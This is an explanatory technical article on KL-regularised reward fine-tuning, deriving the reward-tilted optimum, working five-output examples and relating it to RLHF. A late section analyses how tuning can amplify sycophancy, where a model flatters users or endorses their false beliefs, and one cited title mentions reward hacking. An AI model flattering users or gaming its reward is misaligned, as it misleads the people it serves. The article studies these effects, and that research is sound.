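# Fine-tuning generative models toward reward-tilted distributions: the KL-regularised objective and its relation to RLHF

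## The objective and the terms it uses

In reward fine-tuning, developers adjust a generative model that has already been trained on a large body of data so that its outputs score higher on a numerical measure of quality. They use it to make chatbots more helpful, image generators better at following prompts, and language models better at mathematics. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the measure of quality is a neural network that predicts which outputs people will prefer.

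Much of this work uses the same objective, which is the reward for the model's outputs minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. This objective has an exact solution, the original model with its probabilities reweighted in favour of high-reward outputs.

### Models as probability distributions

A generative model produces new examples of something, such as texts, pictures or melodies. Its output is partly random, so running it twice on the same request usually gives two different results. Training determines how likely each result is, so mathematically the model is a probability distribution over everything it could produce.

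A language model builds this distribution one token at a time. A token is a word or piece of a word, and at each position the model computes a probability for every possible next token given the ones so far. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text. If "The" has probability 0.2 as an opening, "cat" has 0.05 after "The", and "sat" has 0.1 after "The cat", then the model opens with "The cat sat" one time in a thousand. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) defines a language model by this product. A prompt fixes the opening tokens, leaving a distribution over continuations. For most purposes, we can ignore the individual tokens. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) writes x for a complete sequence and treats the model as a distribution over such sequences.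 The same shorthand works for images.

Image models define a probability distribution differently. The diffusion and flow-matching models in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) start with random noise, which a neural network turns into an image step by step. The probability the model gives to a region of the space of images is the share of starting noise that ends up there. Lecture notes for an MIT course on these models accordingly describe generating an image of a dog as sampling from a probability distribution. A language model's probability for a given output can be computed by multiplication alone, but an image model's is intractable, so trainers have to work with approximations.

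The base model p is the model before reward fine-tuning, and q is the fine-tuned model. The support of a model is the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero.

### What happens if only reward counts

A reward function r gives each output a number, with higher meaning better. The number can come from many sources. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues rewarded continuations of fiction passages using the log odds from a classifier that predicts whether an Amazon review is positive. In RLHF, the number comes from a reward model, a network that predicts human preferences. For a mathematics problem, it may be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

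The expected reward, E_q[r(x)], is the average score of the outputs that q produces. It is the natural quantity to maximise, but it is a bad objective by itself because it reaches its maximum only when q puts all its probability on outputs with the highest score. Suppose three possible replies score 5, 4.9 and 1. A model that produces the first two equally often averages 4.95, while a model that always produces the first averages 5. Any probability on the second reply lowers the average, even though that reply is nearly as good.

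Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and distinguish it from the more familiar problems of a flawed reward and a search that fails to find good outputs. Even with a perfect reward and a perfect search, the optimum would be a model that always produces the same highest-reward sequence. They concede that there is a case for accepting this in tasks such as translation, where the user wants only the best output. But they point out that a full distribution also carries information about the model's uncertainty, and that a language model's single most likely output is often poor.

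When several outputs tie for the highest reward, maximising expected reward has no unique solution. Dymetman (2026) notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that every distribution over the tied outputs then achieves the same expected reward, whether it always produces the same one or spreads probability over all of them. With pass/fail rewards, nearly every problem has such ties.

The collapse occurs in practice. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model on the sentiment reward alone, it responded to quite different passages of fiction with the same string, which began "These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier rated such output 99.97% positive. The model settled on one string, as the argument above predicts. The gibberish was a separate problem, which arose because the classifier was trained on real reviews and gave absurd scores to text unlike any of them.

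### KL divergence and its two directions

The usual remedy is to charge the model for departing from p, which requires a measure of departure. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q || p) = the average, over outputs x drawn from q, of log( q(x) / p(x) )

The KL divergence of q from p measures how much q differs from p. It is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over outputs x sampled from q, where q(x) and p(x) are the probabilities of x under each distribution. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

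Take a base model that answers a question "yes" or "no" with probability 0.5 each, and a fine-tuned model that answers "yes" with probability 0.9. Then

KL(q || p) = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

Swapping the two models means averaging over the base model's answers instead:

KL(p || q) = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats.

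So the two directions disagree, and the disagreement grows as the fine-tuned model becomes more one-sided.

| Probability of "yes" under q | KL(q to p), averaged over q | KL(p to q), averaged over p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.511 |
| 0.99 | 0.637 | 1.614 |
| 1 | 0.693 | infinite |

In the bottom row, which matters most, the model never produces "no", and the divergence is 0.693 nats in the first direction and infinite in the second. In general, if q collapses onto one output x, the divergence in the first direction is −log p(x), which is large when x is improbable under the base model but finite as long as the base model can produce x. It becomes infinite when q produces something to which p gives no probability. Penalising the first direction therefore keeps q inside the support of p, though q can drop parts of that support for a finite penalty.

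Practitioners often speak of "KL distance", a usage that Lambert, who teaches a course on RLHF, has corrected in lecture slides. KL divergence is not a true distance because it can change when the two distributions are swapped, and it can violate the triangle inequality (the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route).

The reverse KL averages over the trained model's own outputs, and the forward KL averages over the other distribution's outputs. The other distribution may be the base model or a target that training is trying to match, so "the reverse KL" can mean the divergence from either. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) explains that, when the other distribution is the base model, the forward KL penalises the trained model for giving too little probability to outputs the base model produces, while the reverse KL discourages outputs to which the base model gives low probability.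 In that paper's mathematics experiments on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, the reverse KL worked better, probably because the forward KL kept the model more random than mathematics requires. The experiments covered only one model and one kind of task, and the forward KL could easily work better where varied outputs are the goal.

### The KL-regularised objective

With these pieces the objective takes one line. Choose q to maximise

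J(q) = E_q[r(x)] − β KL(q || p)

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for departing from the base model, and the temperature β sets how much reward it subtracts per nat of KL divergence. Suppose "yes" earns a reward of 1, "no" earns 0, and β is 1. The base model answers "yes" half the time, so it scores 0.5. Moving to 90% "yes" raises the average reward to 0.9 but adds a penalty of 0.368, for a net score of 0.532, slightly better than the base model. Always answering "yes" earns 1 with a penalty of 0.693, for a net score of 0.307, which is worse than the base model.

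The penalty has two parts. Subtracting KL(q || p) is the same as adding the average of log p(x) under q, which favours outputs that are likely under the base model, and the entropy of q, which measures how spread out q is. Neither part is enough alone. Ziegler and colleagues tried an entropy bonus without the log p(x) term and again got gibberish, only slightly more varied. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) considered the log p(x) term without the entropy. The best model is then deterministic again, with all its probability on the option that has the highest combined score of reward and log p(x).

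Ziegler and colleagues give another reason for the penalty, which is that it helps define the task. They asked people to judge only the style of a continuation and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic, so the base model and the reward together define a good continuation.

If q may be any distribution at all, exactly one choice maximises the objective:

p_β(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

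This is the reward-tilted distribution. It multiplies the base model's probability for each output by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divides by Z so that the probabilities sum to one. Z, the normalising constant, is the average of that factor under the base model. The reward must have an upper bound, because otherwise Z may be infinite. In the yes/no example, the formula gives "yes" a probability of about 0.73, for a net value of 0.62, which is higher than any of the options tried above. The next section gives the proof along with the worked example.

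### Where the objective came from

The mathematics predates its use on language models. Dymetman traces it to control theory, the study of how to steer a system toward a goal at the least cost. In *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* (2005), Kappen considered systems subject to random noise that a controller expends effort to guide. The equation for the best control is usually impractical to solve when the system has many dimensions. Kappen showed that if the noise and control costs are suitably related, taking a logarithm makes the equation linear. The solution can then be estimated by simulating random paths of the system and giving more weight to lower-cost ones. Each path's weight is the exponential of minus its cost divided by a constant, which acts like temperature in physics.

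Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (usually cited as 2007) includes the KL divergence in the cost by definition. The system moves between states with known probabilities. A controller can rescale those probabilities freely, but it incurs a cost equal to the KL divergence between the new ones and the old. The best new probabilities are the old ones times exp(−v), rescaled to sum to one, where v is the cost still to come from the next state. With reward in place of negative cost, this is the tilt. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (2009) named a broader class of such problems "KL control" and showed that Kappen's problem was a limiting case.

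Jaques and colleagues applied the idea to a pretrained neural network that wrote melodies by predicting the next note. Its melodies lacked overall structure, so they wrote rules of music theory into a reward. They kept a frozen copy of the network to serve as p and trained a second copy to maximise expected reward divided by a constant c, minus the KL divergence. This is the objective above divided by β, with c in place of β. Listeners rated the new melodies as more pleasing, and a similar experiment on molecules produced a higher share of chemically valid ones. They did not fully trust the reward, because nobody can write down everything that makes a tune good, so they wanted the network to keep most of what it had learned from the data.

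Ziegler and colleagues, at OpenAI, cited that work when they adopted the penalty, and replaced the hand-written rules with a reward model learned from human choices. This recipe became RLHF. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, since updated) that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 still use a KL penalty toward a reference model, but that many recipes for training on automatically checked answers leave it out. For image generators, Mammadov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *WTF?!*, call sampling from the reward-tilted distribution the "prevailing theoretical formulation", though they argue for a different penalty. The symbols vary from paper to paper. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) uses α instead of β, and Mammadov and colleagues multiply the reward by λ, which is 1/β.

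### Target and training

The distribution p_β is the best among all possible distributions. Training adjusts the weights of one particular network, for a limited time and using noisy estimates, so it may not reach p_β. Ziegler and colleagues could check this in their sentiment experiment because they knew the reward exactly. They drew many continuations from the base model and weighted each by exp(r(x)/β) to estimate how much reward the tilted distribution would earn at a given KL divergence. After two million training continuations, the number used in their main experiments, their models fell well short of that estimate. Longer training closed most of the gap. They could make the comparison only for fairly mild tilts, because the base model too rarely produces the outputs that a strong tilt favours.

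When a fine-tuned model performs poorly, the developer therefore needs to establish separately what distribution the objective specifies and whether training produced it. For instance, Passaro and colleagues report that image models under aggressive reward optimisation lose variety and drift away from the base model. If the tilted distribution is itself that narrow, the developer has to change the reward, β or the penalty, because a better training algorithm will only reach the same distribution sooner. If the tilted distribution is varied but the model's outputs are not, the problem is in the training.

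## A five-output model worked by hand: why the optimum is a reweighted base model, and what β does

Suppose a base model has only five possible replies to a prompt, A to E, which the reward function scores 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. As is often the case, the better replies are less likely: A has probability 0.50, B 0.30, C 0.15, D 0.04 and E 0.01. The model's average reward is 0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.04 × 3 + 0.01 × 4 = 0.76.

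Tilting this model with β = 1 multiplies each output's probability by e raised to the power of its reward. The five products are 0.500, 0.815, 1.108, 0.803 and 0.546, and their sum, about 3.77, is the normalising constant Z. Dividing each product by Z gives the tilted probabilities 0.133, 0.216, 0.294, 0.213 and 0.145. The average reward is now 2.02, and the KL divergence from the base model is 0.69 nats. At β = 1, the objective J is the average reward minus the KL divergence, which is 1.33.

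Other models score lower. The base model has no penalty, but its average reward is only 0.76. A model that always gives reply E has a reward of 4 and a penalty of −log 0.01 = 4.61, for a net score of −0.61. A model that gives all five replies equally often comes close, with an average reward of 2.00, a penalty of 0.71 and a net score of 1.29.

### Why no other model scores higher

The proof takes four lines of algebra. Start with the definition of the tilted distribution, p_β(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z, and take logarithms:

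log p_β(x) = log p(x) + r(x)/β − log Z

Subtract both sides from log q(x), where q is any other model:

log( q(x) / p_β(x) ) = log( q(x) / p(x) ) − r(x)/β + log Z

Now average over outputs drawn from q. The left side becomes KL(q || p_β), and the first term on the right becomes KL(q || p). Z is the same for every output, so averaging leaves it alone:

KL(q || p_β) = KL(q || p) − E_q[r(x)]/β + log Z

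Multiply by β and rearrange:

E_q[r(x)] − β KL(q || p) = β log Z − β KL(q || p_β)

The left side is the objective J(q). On the right, only the last term depends on q. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The maximum of J is therefore β log Z, and only p_β reaches it.

The argument uses no calculus. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives a family of such results, usually proved by more elaborate methods, from one identity and the fact that KL divergence cannot be negative. Physicists call the same tilted form the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution.

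The last equation also gives the exact shortfall of any suboptimal model, β KL(q || p_β), which *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) calls the regret. For the model that gives all five replies equally often, the regret is 0.04. For the model that always gives reply E, it is −log 0.145 = 1.93, which accounts for the drop from 1.33 to −0.61.

In practice q is a neural network that can represent only some distributions. As Dymetman observes in the paper on binary rewards, the equation still holds for each of those distributions, so maximising the penalised reward over them is the same as minimising the reverse KL divergence, KL(q || p_β). *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two objectives also have the same gradients, up to a constant factor.

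### The conditions

Z has to be finite. It always is when there are finitely many outputs and the rewards are finite, which covers any language model with a cap on the length of its replies. With infinitely many outputs, an upper bound on the reward is enough but not necessary, because Z is also finite if very high rewards are sufficiently rare under the base model.

The condition can fail if the base model's rewards follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance of a reward above t is e^(−t). Then Z equals β/(β − 1) when β is above 1, and is infinite when β is 1 or less. When Z is infinite, the objective has no maximum, because shifting probability further into the high-reward tail can always increase it.

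The other condition is that q stays inside the support of p, since the penalty is otherwise infinite. The tilt meets this condition because it multiplies each base probability by a positive number, so p_β has the same support as p. Tilting can therefore make a rare reply common, but it cannot add a reply that the base model never gives.

This is less restrictive for language models than it seems, because they usually give every sequence of tokens some positive probability. In practice, the obstacle is that a good output can be extremely rare. If the base model gives an excellent proof a probability of e^(−100), the proof needs a reward advantage of about 100β to become a likely output.

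### The same model at three temperatures

Changing β changes how far the tilt goes:

| | Reward | Base model | β = 4 | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.402 | 0.133 | 0.000005 |
| Probability of B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.310 | 0.216 | 0.0002 |
| Probability of C | 2 | 0.15 | 0.199 | 0.294 | 0.005 |
| Probability of D | 3 | 0.04 | 0.068 | 0.213 | 0.068 |
| Probability of E | 4 | 0.01 | 0.022 | 0.145 | 0.927 |
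| Z | | | 1.24 | 3.77 | 95,835 |
| Average reward | | 0.76 | 1.00 | 2.02 | 3.92 |
| KL from base (nats) | | 0 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 4.22 |
| Objective J | | | 0.87 | 1.33 | 2.87 |

At β = 4 the model barely changes. Reply A is still the most likely, and the average reward rises by only 0.24. At β = 1 all five replies are reasonably common. At β = 0.25 the reply that the base model gave 1% of the time appears 93% of the time.

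There is a shortcut for the KL row. The logarithm of p_β(x)/p(x) is r(x)/β − log Z, so averaging it under p_β gives

KL(p_β || p) = E_{p_β}[r(x)]/β − log Z

At β = 1 this is 2.02 − 1.33 = 0.69.

### Comparing two outputs

Z is easy to compute for five replies. For a real language model it is a sum over more texts than anyone could list. It cancels, however, when we divide the probability of one output by that of another:

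log( p_β(x) / p_β(y) ) = log( p(x) / p(y) ) + ( r(x) − r(y) ) / β

The first term comes from the base model and the second from the reward, and β sets their relative weight. The base model produces A fifty times as often as E, but E's reward is higher by 4. At β = 1, the tilt therefore multiplies the ratio of E's probability to A's by e⁴, or about 54.6, which makes E about 9% more likely than A.

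GX-Chen and colleagues use this formula to examine how the choice of temperature β affects the tilted distribution. If two outputs are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, the tilted distribution makes the higher-reward output more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. A reward difference that small could easily be noise in a learned reward model. If two outputs have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the base model at every temperature, which is one reason fine-tuned models can lack variety.

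When one output has the higher reward and the other has the higher base probability, they are equally likely at exactly one temperature:

β = ( r(x) − r(y) ) / ( log p(y) − log p(x) )

Above this temperature, the model gives more probability to the output that was more likely under the base model, and below it, to the one with the higher reward. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the formula on a small simulated problem with two high-reward regions, one with a reward of 0.75 and the other with a reward of 1.0 but less base probability. The formula predicted a switch at β = 0.132, and the optimised model switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

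For the five replies, these crossings are unevenly spaced. As β falls, the most likely reply changes from A to B at about 1.96, and from B to C at 1.44. D leads only between about 0.76 and 0.72, and E is the most likely reply at every lower β. A small change in β can therefore change which reply is most likely or make almost no difference, depending on the starting value.

### Very large and very small β

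As β grows, r(x)/β shrinks toward zero for every output, and each factor exp(r(x)/β) approaches 1. The tilted distribution returns to the base model.

As β shrinks toward zero, even a slight advantage in reward eventually outweighs any difference in base probability, and the model concentrates on the highest-reward output in the support of p. At β = 0.1, the model gives a reply other than E only about 1 time in 5,000. The KL divergence approaches a limit of −log 0.01 = 4.61 nats, its value for a model that always gives reply E, and has already reached 4.22 nats at β = 0.25.

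If several outputs tie for the highest reward, then as β approaches zero the optimal model divides the probability among them in the base model's proportions, as happens with pass/fail rewards. Setting β to exactly zero removes the penalty, so any division among the tied outputs is equally good. If the rewards approach a ceiling that no output reaches, the objective with β = 0 has no best model.

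β is not the "temperature" setting that users of language models adjust to make replies more or less random. That setting flattens or sharpens the model's own probabilities and takes no account of reward. The two are related, as *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) shows: adding a multiple of log p(x) to the reward has the same effect as sharpening the base model before tilting it. If the reward is log p(x) alone and β is 1, for example, the optimum is the base model with its probabilities squared and rescaled. Reply A would then have a probability of 0.69 instead of 0.50.

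### Changes to the reward that do and do not matter

Adding a constant c to every reward multiplies every factor exp(r(x)/β) by exp(c/β). It also multiplies Z by exp(c/β), so the tilted probabilities don't change, and only differences in reward matter. This is convenient for RLHF because a reward model learns from comparisons between replies, which only provide information about how much better one is than another. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, since each prompt has its own distribution over replies and its own Z.

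Multiplying the reward and β by the same positive number also leaves the optimum unchanged, because it depends on them only through the ratio r(x)/β. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) uses this to divide β out of its formulas. A value of β therefore means little without the scale of the rewards. For example, β = 0.1 with rewards between 0 and 1 specifies the same model as β = 10 with those rewards multiplied by 100. If a retrained reward model's scores are twice as spread out, keeping β the same has the effect of halving it.

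Other changes to the reward do alter the optimum, even if they keep the outputs in the same order. Squaring the five rewards gives 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16, which raises E's probability at β = 1 from 14.5% to 99.6%. A reward therefore has to get the gaps between outputs right as well as their order, because the sizes of the gaps determine how strongly the model favours one output over another.

Tilts also add up. Suppose a developer tilts p using reward r₁ at temperature β₁, then treats the result as a new base model and tilts it using reward r₂ at temperature β₂. The final distribution is proportional to

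p(x) exp( r₁(x)/β₁ + r₂(x)/β₂ )

The order makes no difference, and a single tilt with the combined exponent gives the same result.

This matters for reference resetting, in which trainers periodically replace the reference model in the KL penalty with the latest version of the model they are training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests this technique in RLHF experiments. Because tilts add up, k rounds at temperature β produce the same distribution as one round at β/k, provided each round reaches its optimum. Four rounds at β = 1 would give the five-reply model the distribution in the last column of the table.

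The penalties in those rounds give little indication of how far the model has moved from the original base model. The KL divergences from each round's starting point are 0.69, 0.56, 0.20 and 0.06 nats, about 1.5 in total, but the final model's divergence from the original base model is 4.22 nats. Someone who monitored only the penalty would see it fall each round and could conclude that the model was settling close to where it began.

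### The most reward for a given KL divergence

Developers often think of limiting KL divergence rather than penalising it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes much of the research on RLHF training as working out how to use a "KL budget". The tilted distribution also maximises expected reward under such a limit.

Let K be the KL divergence of p_β from the base model, and let q be any model whose divergence is K or less. Since p_β maximises J,

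E_q[r(x)] − β KL(q || p) ≤ E_{p_β}[r(x)] − β K

Moving the penalty to the right gives

E_q[r(x)] ≤ E_{p_β}[r(x)] − β ( K − KL(q || p) )

The bracket cannot be negative, because q stays within the limit. So q's average reward is no higher than p_β's, and the two are equal only if q is p_β. The argument also works in reverse. Dymetman shows that p_β has the smallest KL divergence from the base model among all models with the same average reward.

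Sweeping β from large to small therefore traces a frontier, the highest average reward achievable at each KL divergence. The model that gives all five replies equally often lies just inside this frontier. Its average reward is slightly lower than that of the tilted model at β = 1 (2.00 against 2.02), and its divergence is slightly higher (0.71 nats against 0.69).

The slope of the frontier is β. At a fixed β, the tilted model maximises J, so a very small step along the frontier leaves J almost unchanged, and the extra reward must be about β times the extra KL divergence. Another 0.01 nats adds about 0.04 to the reward at β = 4, but only about 0.0025 at β = 0.25. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) describes β as a Lagrange multiplier, the term in optimisation theory for the rate at which the best achievable value improves as a constraint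 is loosened. Setting a limit of K nats gives the same model as setting the matching β, provided the limit is low enough to constrain the model. In the example, a limit of 4.61 nats or more lets the model give reply E every time, and no positive β produces that model.

With many prompts, the equivalence depends on whether the KL limit applies to the average or to each prompt. Mroueh limits the average KL divergence over all prompts, so the solution uses one β throughout and diverges more on prompts where the rewards of the replies vary widely. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) imposes the same limit on every prompt separately, which requires a different β for each. The usual training objective has a single β and so corresponds to the limit on the average, which means the model can change a lot on a few prompts even when the average divergence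 is modest.

We can also judge other methods against the frontier. In best-of-N sampling, developers leave the base model as it is, draw N replies and keep the one with the highest reward. For the five-reply model, best-of-4 sampling has an average reward of 1.75 and a KL divergence of 0.57 nats. A tilt with the same divergence (β ≈ 1.09) has an average reward of 1.89. Many papers take the divergence of best-of-N to be log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.64 for N = 4. Mroueh proves that this formula is in general an upper bound.

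Yang and colleagues prove that if a model stays within the KL limit and its average reward is within ε of the best possible, its KL divergence from the tilted distribution p_β is at most ε/β. For best-of-4, the reward gap is about 0.14 and the divergence from the matching tilt is 0.12 nats. They also show, under the simplifying assumptions that tokens are independent and the reward adds up over them, that best-of-N and the tilt earn nearly the same reward when outputs are long. They offer this as an explanation for best-of-N's strong results in experiments, where it often beats models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. The ε/β bound loosens as β gets smaller. At β = 0.01, a reward gap of 0.05 allows a divergence of up to 5 nats, so two models can earn almost the same reward while giving very different replies.

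### How other traits change with β

Developers also care about traits that the reward does not directly measure, such as the length of replies or how often they flatter the user. Let g(x) be the amount of some trait in output x. Its average under the tilted model is

E_{p_β}[g(x)] = E_p[ g(x) exp(r(x)/β) ] / Z

Write λ for 1/β, the strength of the tilt. Differentiating the numerator with respect to λ brings down a factor of r(x), and so does differentiating Z. The quotient rule then gives

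d/dλ E_{p_β}[g(x)] = E_{p_β}[g(x) r(x)] − E_{p_β}[g(x)] E_{p_β}[r(x)]

The right side is the covariance of g and r under the tilted model, which is positive when outputs with more of the trait tend to have higher rewards. A trait can therefore become more common even if nobody intended to reward it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves this formula and uses it to study sycophancy, the tendency of a model to endorse a user's false beliefs.

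If the trait is the reward itself, the covariance is the variance of the reward, which cannot be negative. Average reward therefore never falls as the tilt gets stronger. If the trait is "the reply is x", the formula becomes

d/dλ p_β(x) = p_β(x) ( r(x) − E_{p_β}[r(x)] )

As β falls, a reply becomes more likely as long as its reward is above the current average, and less likely once the average exceeds its reward. This explains some odd entries in the table. B's reward is 1, and its probability peaks near β = 4, where the average reward reaches 1. D's probability peaks at about 0.30 near β = 0.58, then falls to 0.068 by β = 0.25, the same value it had at β = 4.

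Because the covariance depends on the current model, its sign can change. Suppose A and E both flatter the user and the other replies do not. Flattering replies make up 51% of the base model's output. Their average reward is 0.08, against 1.47 for the rest, so a slight tilt makes flattery rarer. The covariance under the base model is −0.348, which predicts a fall of about 0.087 in flattery's share at β = 4, and the actual fall is 0.086. As β decreases further, flattery falls to a low of about 28% near β = 1. Then E, the best reply, begins to dominate, and at β = 0.25 flattery makes up 93% of the output.

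Shapira and colleagues consider a trait that each reply either has or lacks. They show that the tilt makes the trait more common exactly when exp(r(x)/β) has a higher average among the base model's outputs with the trait than among those without it. As β shrinks, the highest-reward outputs dominate these averages, so a few rare replies with extreme rewards can reverse the direction of the change. The change is also proportional to the share of base outputs with the trait times the share without it. If the base model almost never flatters the user, a moderate tilt will increase flattery only slightly, if at all. A developer who measures a trait after mild fine-tuning therefore cannot safely extrapolate to stronger fine-tuning.

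### When rewards follow a normal distribution

For one common shape of reward distribution, the whole frontier has a simple formula. Suppose the rewards of the base model's outputs follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. Their density is proportional to exp(−(r − m)²/(2σ²)). The tilt multiplies this by exp(r/β), and completing the square in the exponent gives

−(r − m)²/(2σ²) + r/β = −(r − m − σ²/β)²/(2σ²) + m/β + σ²/(2β²)

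The first term on the right describes another normal distribution with the same standard deviation, whose mean is higher by σ²/β. This is the gain in average reward. The remaining terms do not depend on r, and together they equal log Z. Putting them into the shortcut for the KL divergence gives

KL(p_β || p) = (m + σ²/β)/β − m/β − σ²/(2β²) = σ²/(2β²)

Eliminating β from the two results leaves

gain = σ √( 2 KL(p_β || p) )

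Doubling the gain thus requires four times the KL divergence. If σ is 1, a gain of 1 requires 0.5 nats, a gain of 2 requires 2 nats and a gain of 4 requires 8 nats.

No training method can beat this curve. The optimality proof shows that J(q) is at most β log Z for every model q and every β, so a model with KL divergence K has a gain of at most βK + σ²/(2β). This bound is tightest at β = σ/√(2K), where it equals σ√(2K). *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same argument in a model where every possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward. Mroueh extends the bound to any reward whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For rewards with heavier tails, the bound includes an extra term that grows in proportion to the KL divergence, so larger gains may be possible.

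The limit therefore comes from the base model and the reward together. A better optimisation algorithm can bring a model closer to the frontier, but moving the frontier requires a base model that produces very good outputs more often.

The five-reply model shows how far the law holds when rewards are not normally distributed. Under the base model, the rewards' standard deviation is 0.92. At β = 4 the law predicts a gain of 0.23, close to the actual 0.24. The normal formulas are a good approximation for any gentle tilt, because it leaves the variance of the reward almost unchanged. At β = 1 the law predicts 1.08, but the actual gain is 1.26. The rewards have a long upper tail, so the tilt increases their variance from 0.84 to 1.54, and each further step brings more reward than it would with a normal distribution. But the gain can never exceed 3.24, however small β becomes, because no reply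 scores above 4.

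## Language models tuned on human preferences

In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons of outputs, then fine-tune a language model to score well on it. Ziegler and colleagues developed this method on short tasks, such as continuing a passage of fiction. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) applied it to summarising Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) extended it to the full range of requests that customers sent to OpenAI, producing InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Labellers preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

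### From comparisons to a reward

Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent numerical scores, so they showed labellers four continuations at a time and asked for the best one. About 5,000 such choices were enough for the fiction tasks. Stiennon and colleagues showed labellers two summaries at a time and published about 65,000 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine replies to the same prompt, which saves effort because a ranking of nine replies gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

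The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for rating competitors from their wins and losses, turns these choices into numbers. It gives each output a score r and assumes that

P(people prefer x to y) = exp(r(x)) / ( exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y)) )

The odds that people choose x over y are therefore exp(r(x) − r(y)). If they choose x three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap between the scores is log 3, about 1.10. For a choice among four outputs, the denominator of the choice probability has four terms, one for each output.

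The reward model is a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score instead of probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts its weights to maximise the probability of the labellers' choices under the formula.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that odds multiply. If people prefer x to y by 3 to 1 and y to z by 3 to 1, the model implies that they prefer x to z by 9 to 1. Real preferences need not follow this rule, and people also disagree with one another. The labellers who produced the training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on four of five groups of labellers predicted those groups' choices with 72% accuracy and the fifth group's with 70%.

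The tilt is also exponential in the reward, so the two formulas combine:

p_β(x) / p_β(y) = ( p(x) / p(y) ) × ( odds that people prefer x to y )^(1/β)

If people prefer one reply to another by 3 to 1, the ratio of the preferred reply's probability to the other's is three times as high in the optimal model at β = 1 as in the base model. At β = 0.02, the value in the InstructGPT work, the factor is 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³. A moderate majority among labellers thus becomes near-certainty in the optimal model, which is one reason errors in the reward model, covered in a later section, matter so much. The same formula makes it possible to learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, as the section on direct preference optimisation explains.

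### A separate target for each prompt

In RLHF, the base model p has usually been fine-tuned already. Stiennon and colleagues started from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries, and Ouyang and colleagues from a GPT-3 model trained on answers that labellers wrote to prompts. For their fiction tasks, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 on books, sharpened its token probabilities with a sampling temperature of 0.7, and used the result as p. The tilt reweights the distribution that these earlier steps produce.

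Write c for the prompt. The target is then

p_β(x | c) = p(x | c) exp(r(c, x)/β) / Z(c)

with a separate normalising constant Z(c) for each prompt. The training objective averages J over prompts. If q could be any distribution at all, each prompt would be a separate problem with its own solution.

Labellers only compare replies to the same prompt, so their choices determine the reward only up to an additive constant for each prompt. As the previous section showed, this constant does not change the target distribution.

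Ouyang and colleagues used this freedom to shift the rewards so that the labellers' own answers scored zero on average. Ziegler and colleagues also rescaled the rewards to have a variance of 1 under the base model. Rescaling, unlike shifting, changes the target distribution for a given β.

### The penalty as part of the reward

The KL divergence between two language models compares whole replies, but it splits into one term per token. The probability of a reply is a product of token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

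log( q(x | c) / p(x | c) ) = Σ_t log( q(x_t | c, x_<t) / p(x_t | c, x_<t) )

Here x_t is the token at position t and x_<t are the tokens before it. In the earlier example, the base model gives "The", "cat" and "sat" probabilities of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1. If fine-tuning raises these to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the three terms are log 1.5 = 0.41, log 4 = 1.39 and 0. They add up to 1.79, which is log 6, so the phrase is six times as likely as before.

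All three teams subtract this quantity from the reward:

R(c, x) = r(c, x) − β log( q(x | c) / p(x | c) )

The average of R over the model's own replies is the objective J. Training subtracts each token's share of the penalty at that token and adds the reward model's score once, at the end of the reply. The penalty for a single reply is negative when fine-tuning has made that reply less likely, but the average penalty over the model's own replies is never negative.

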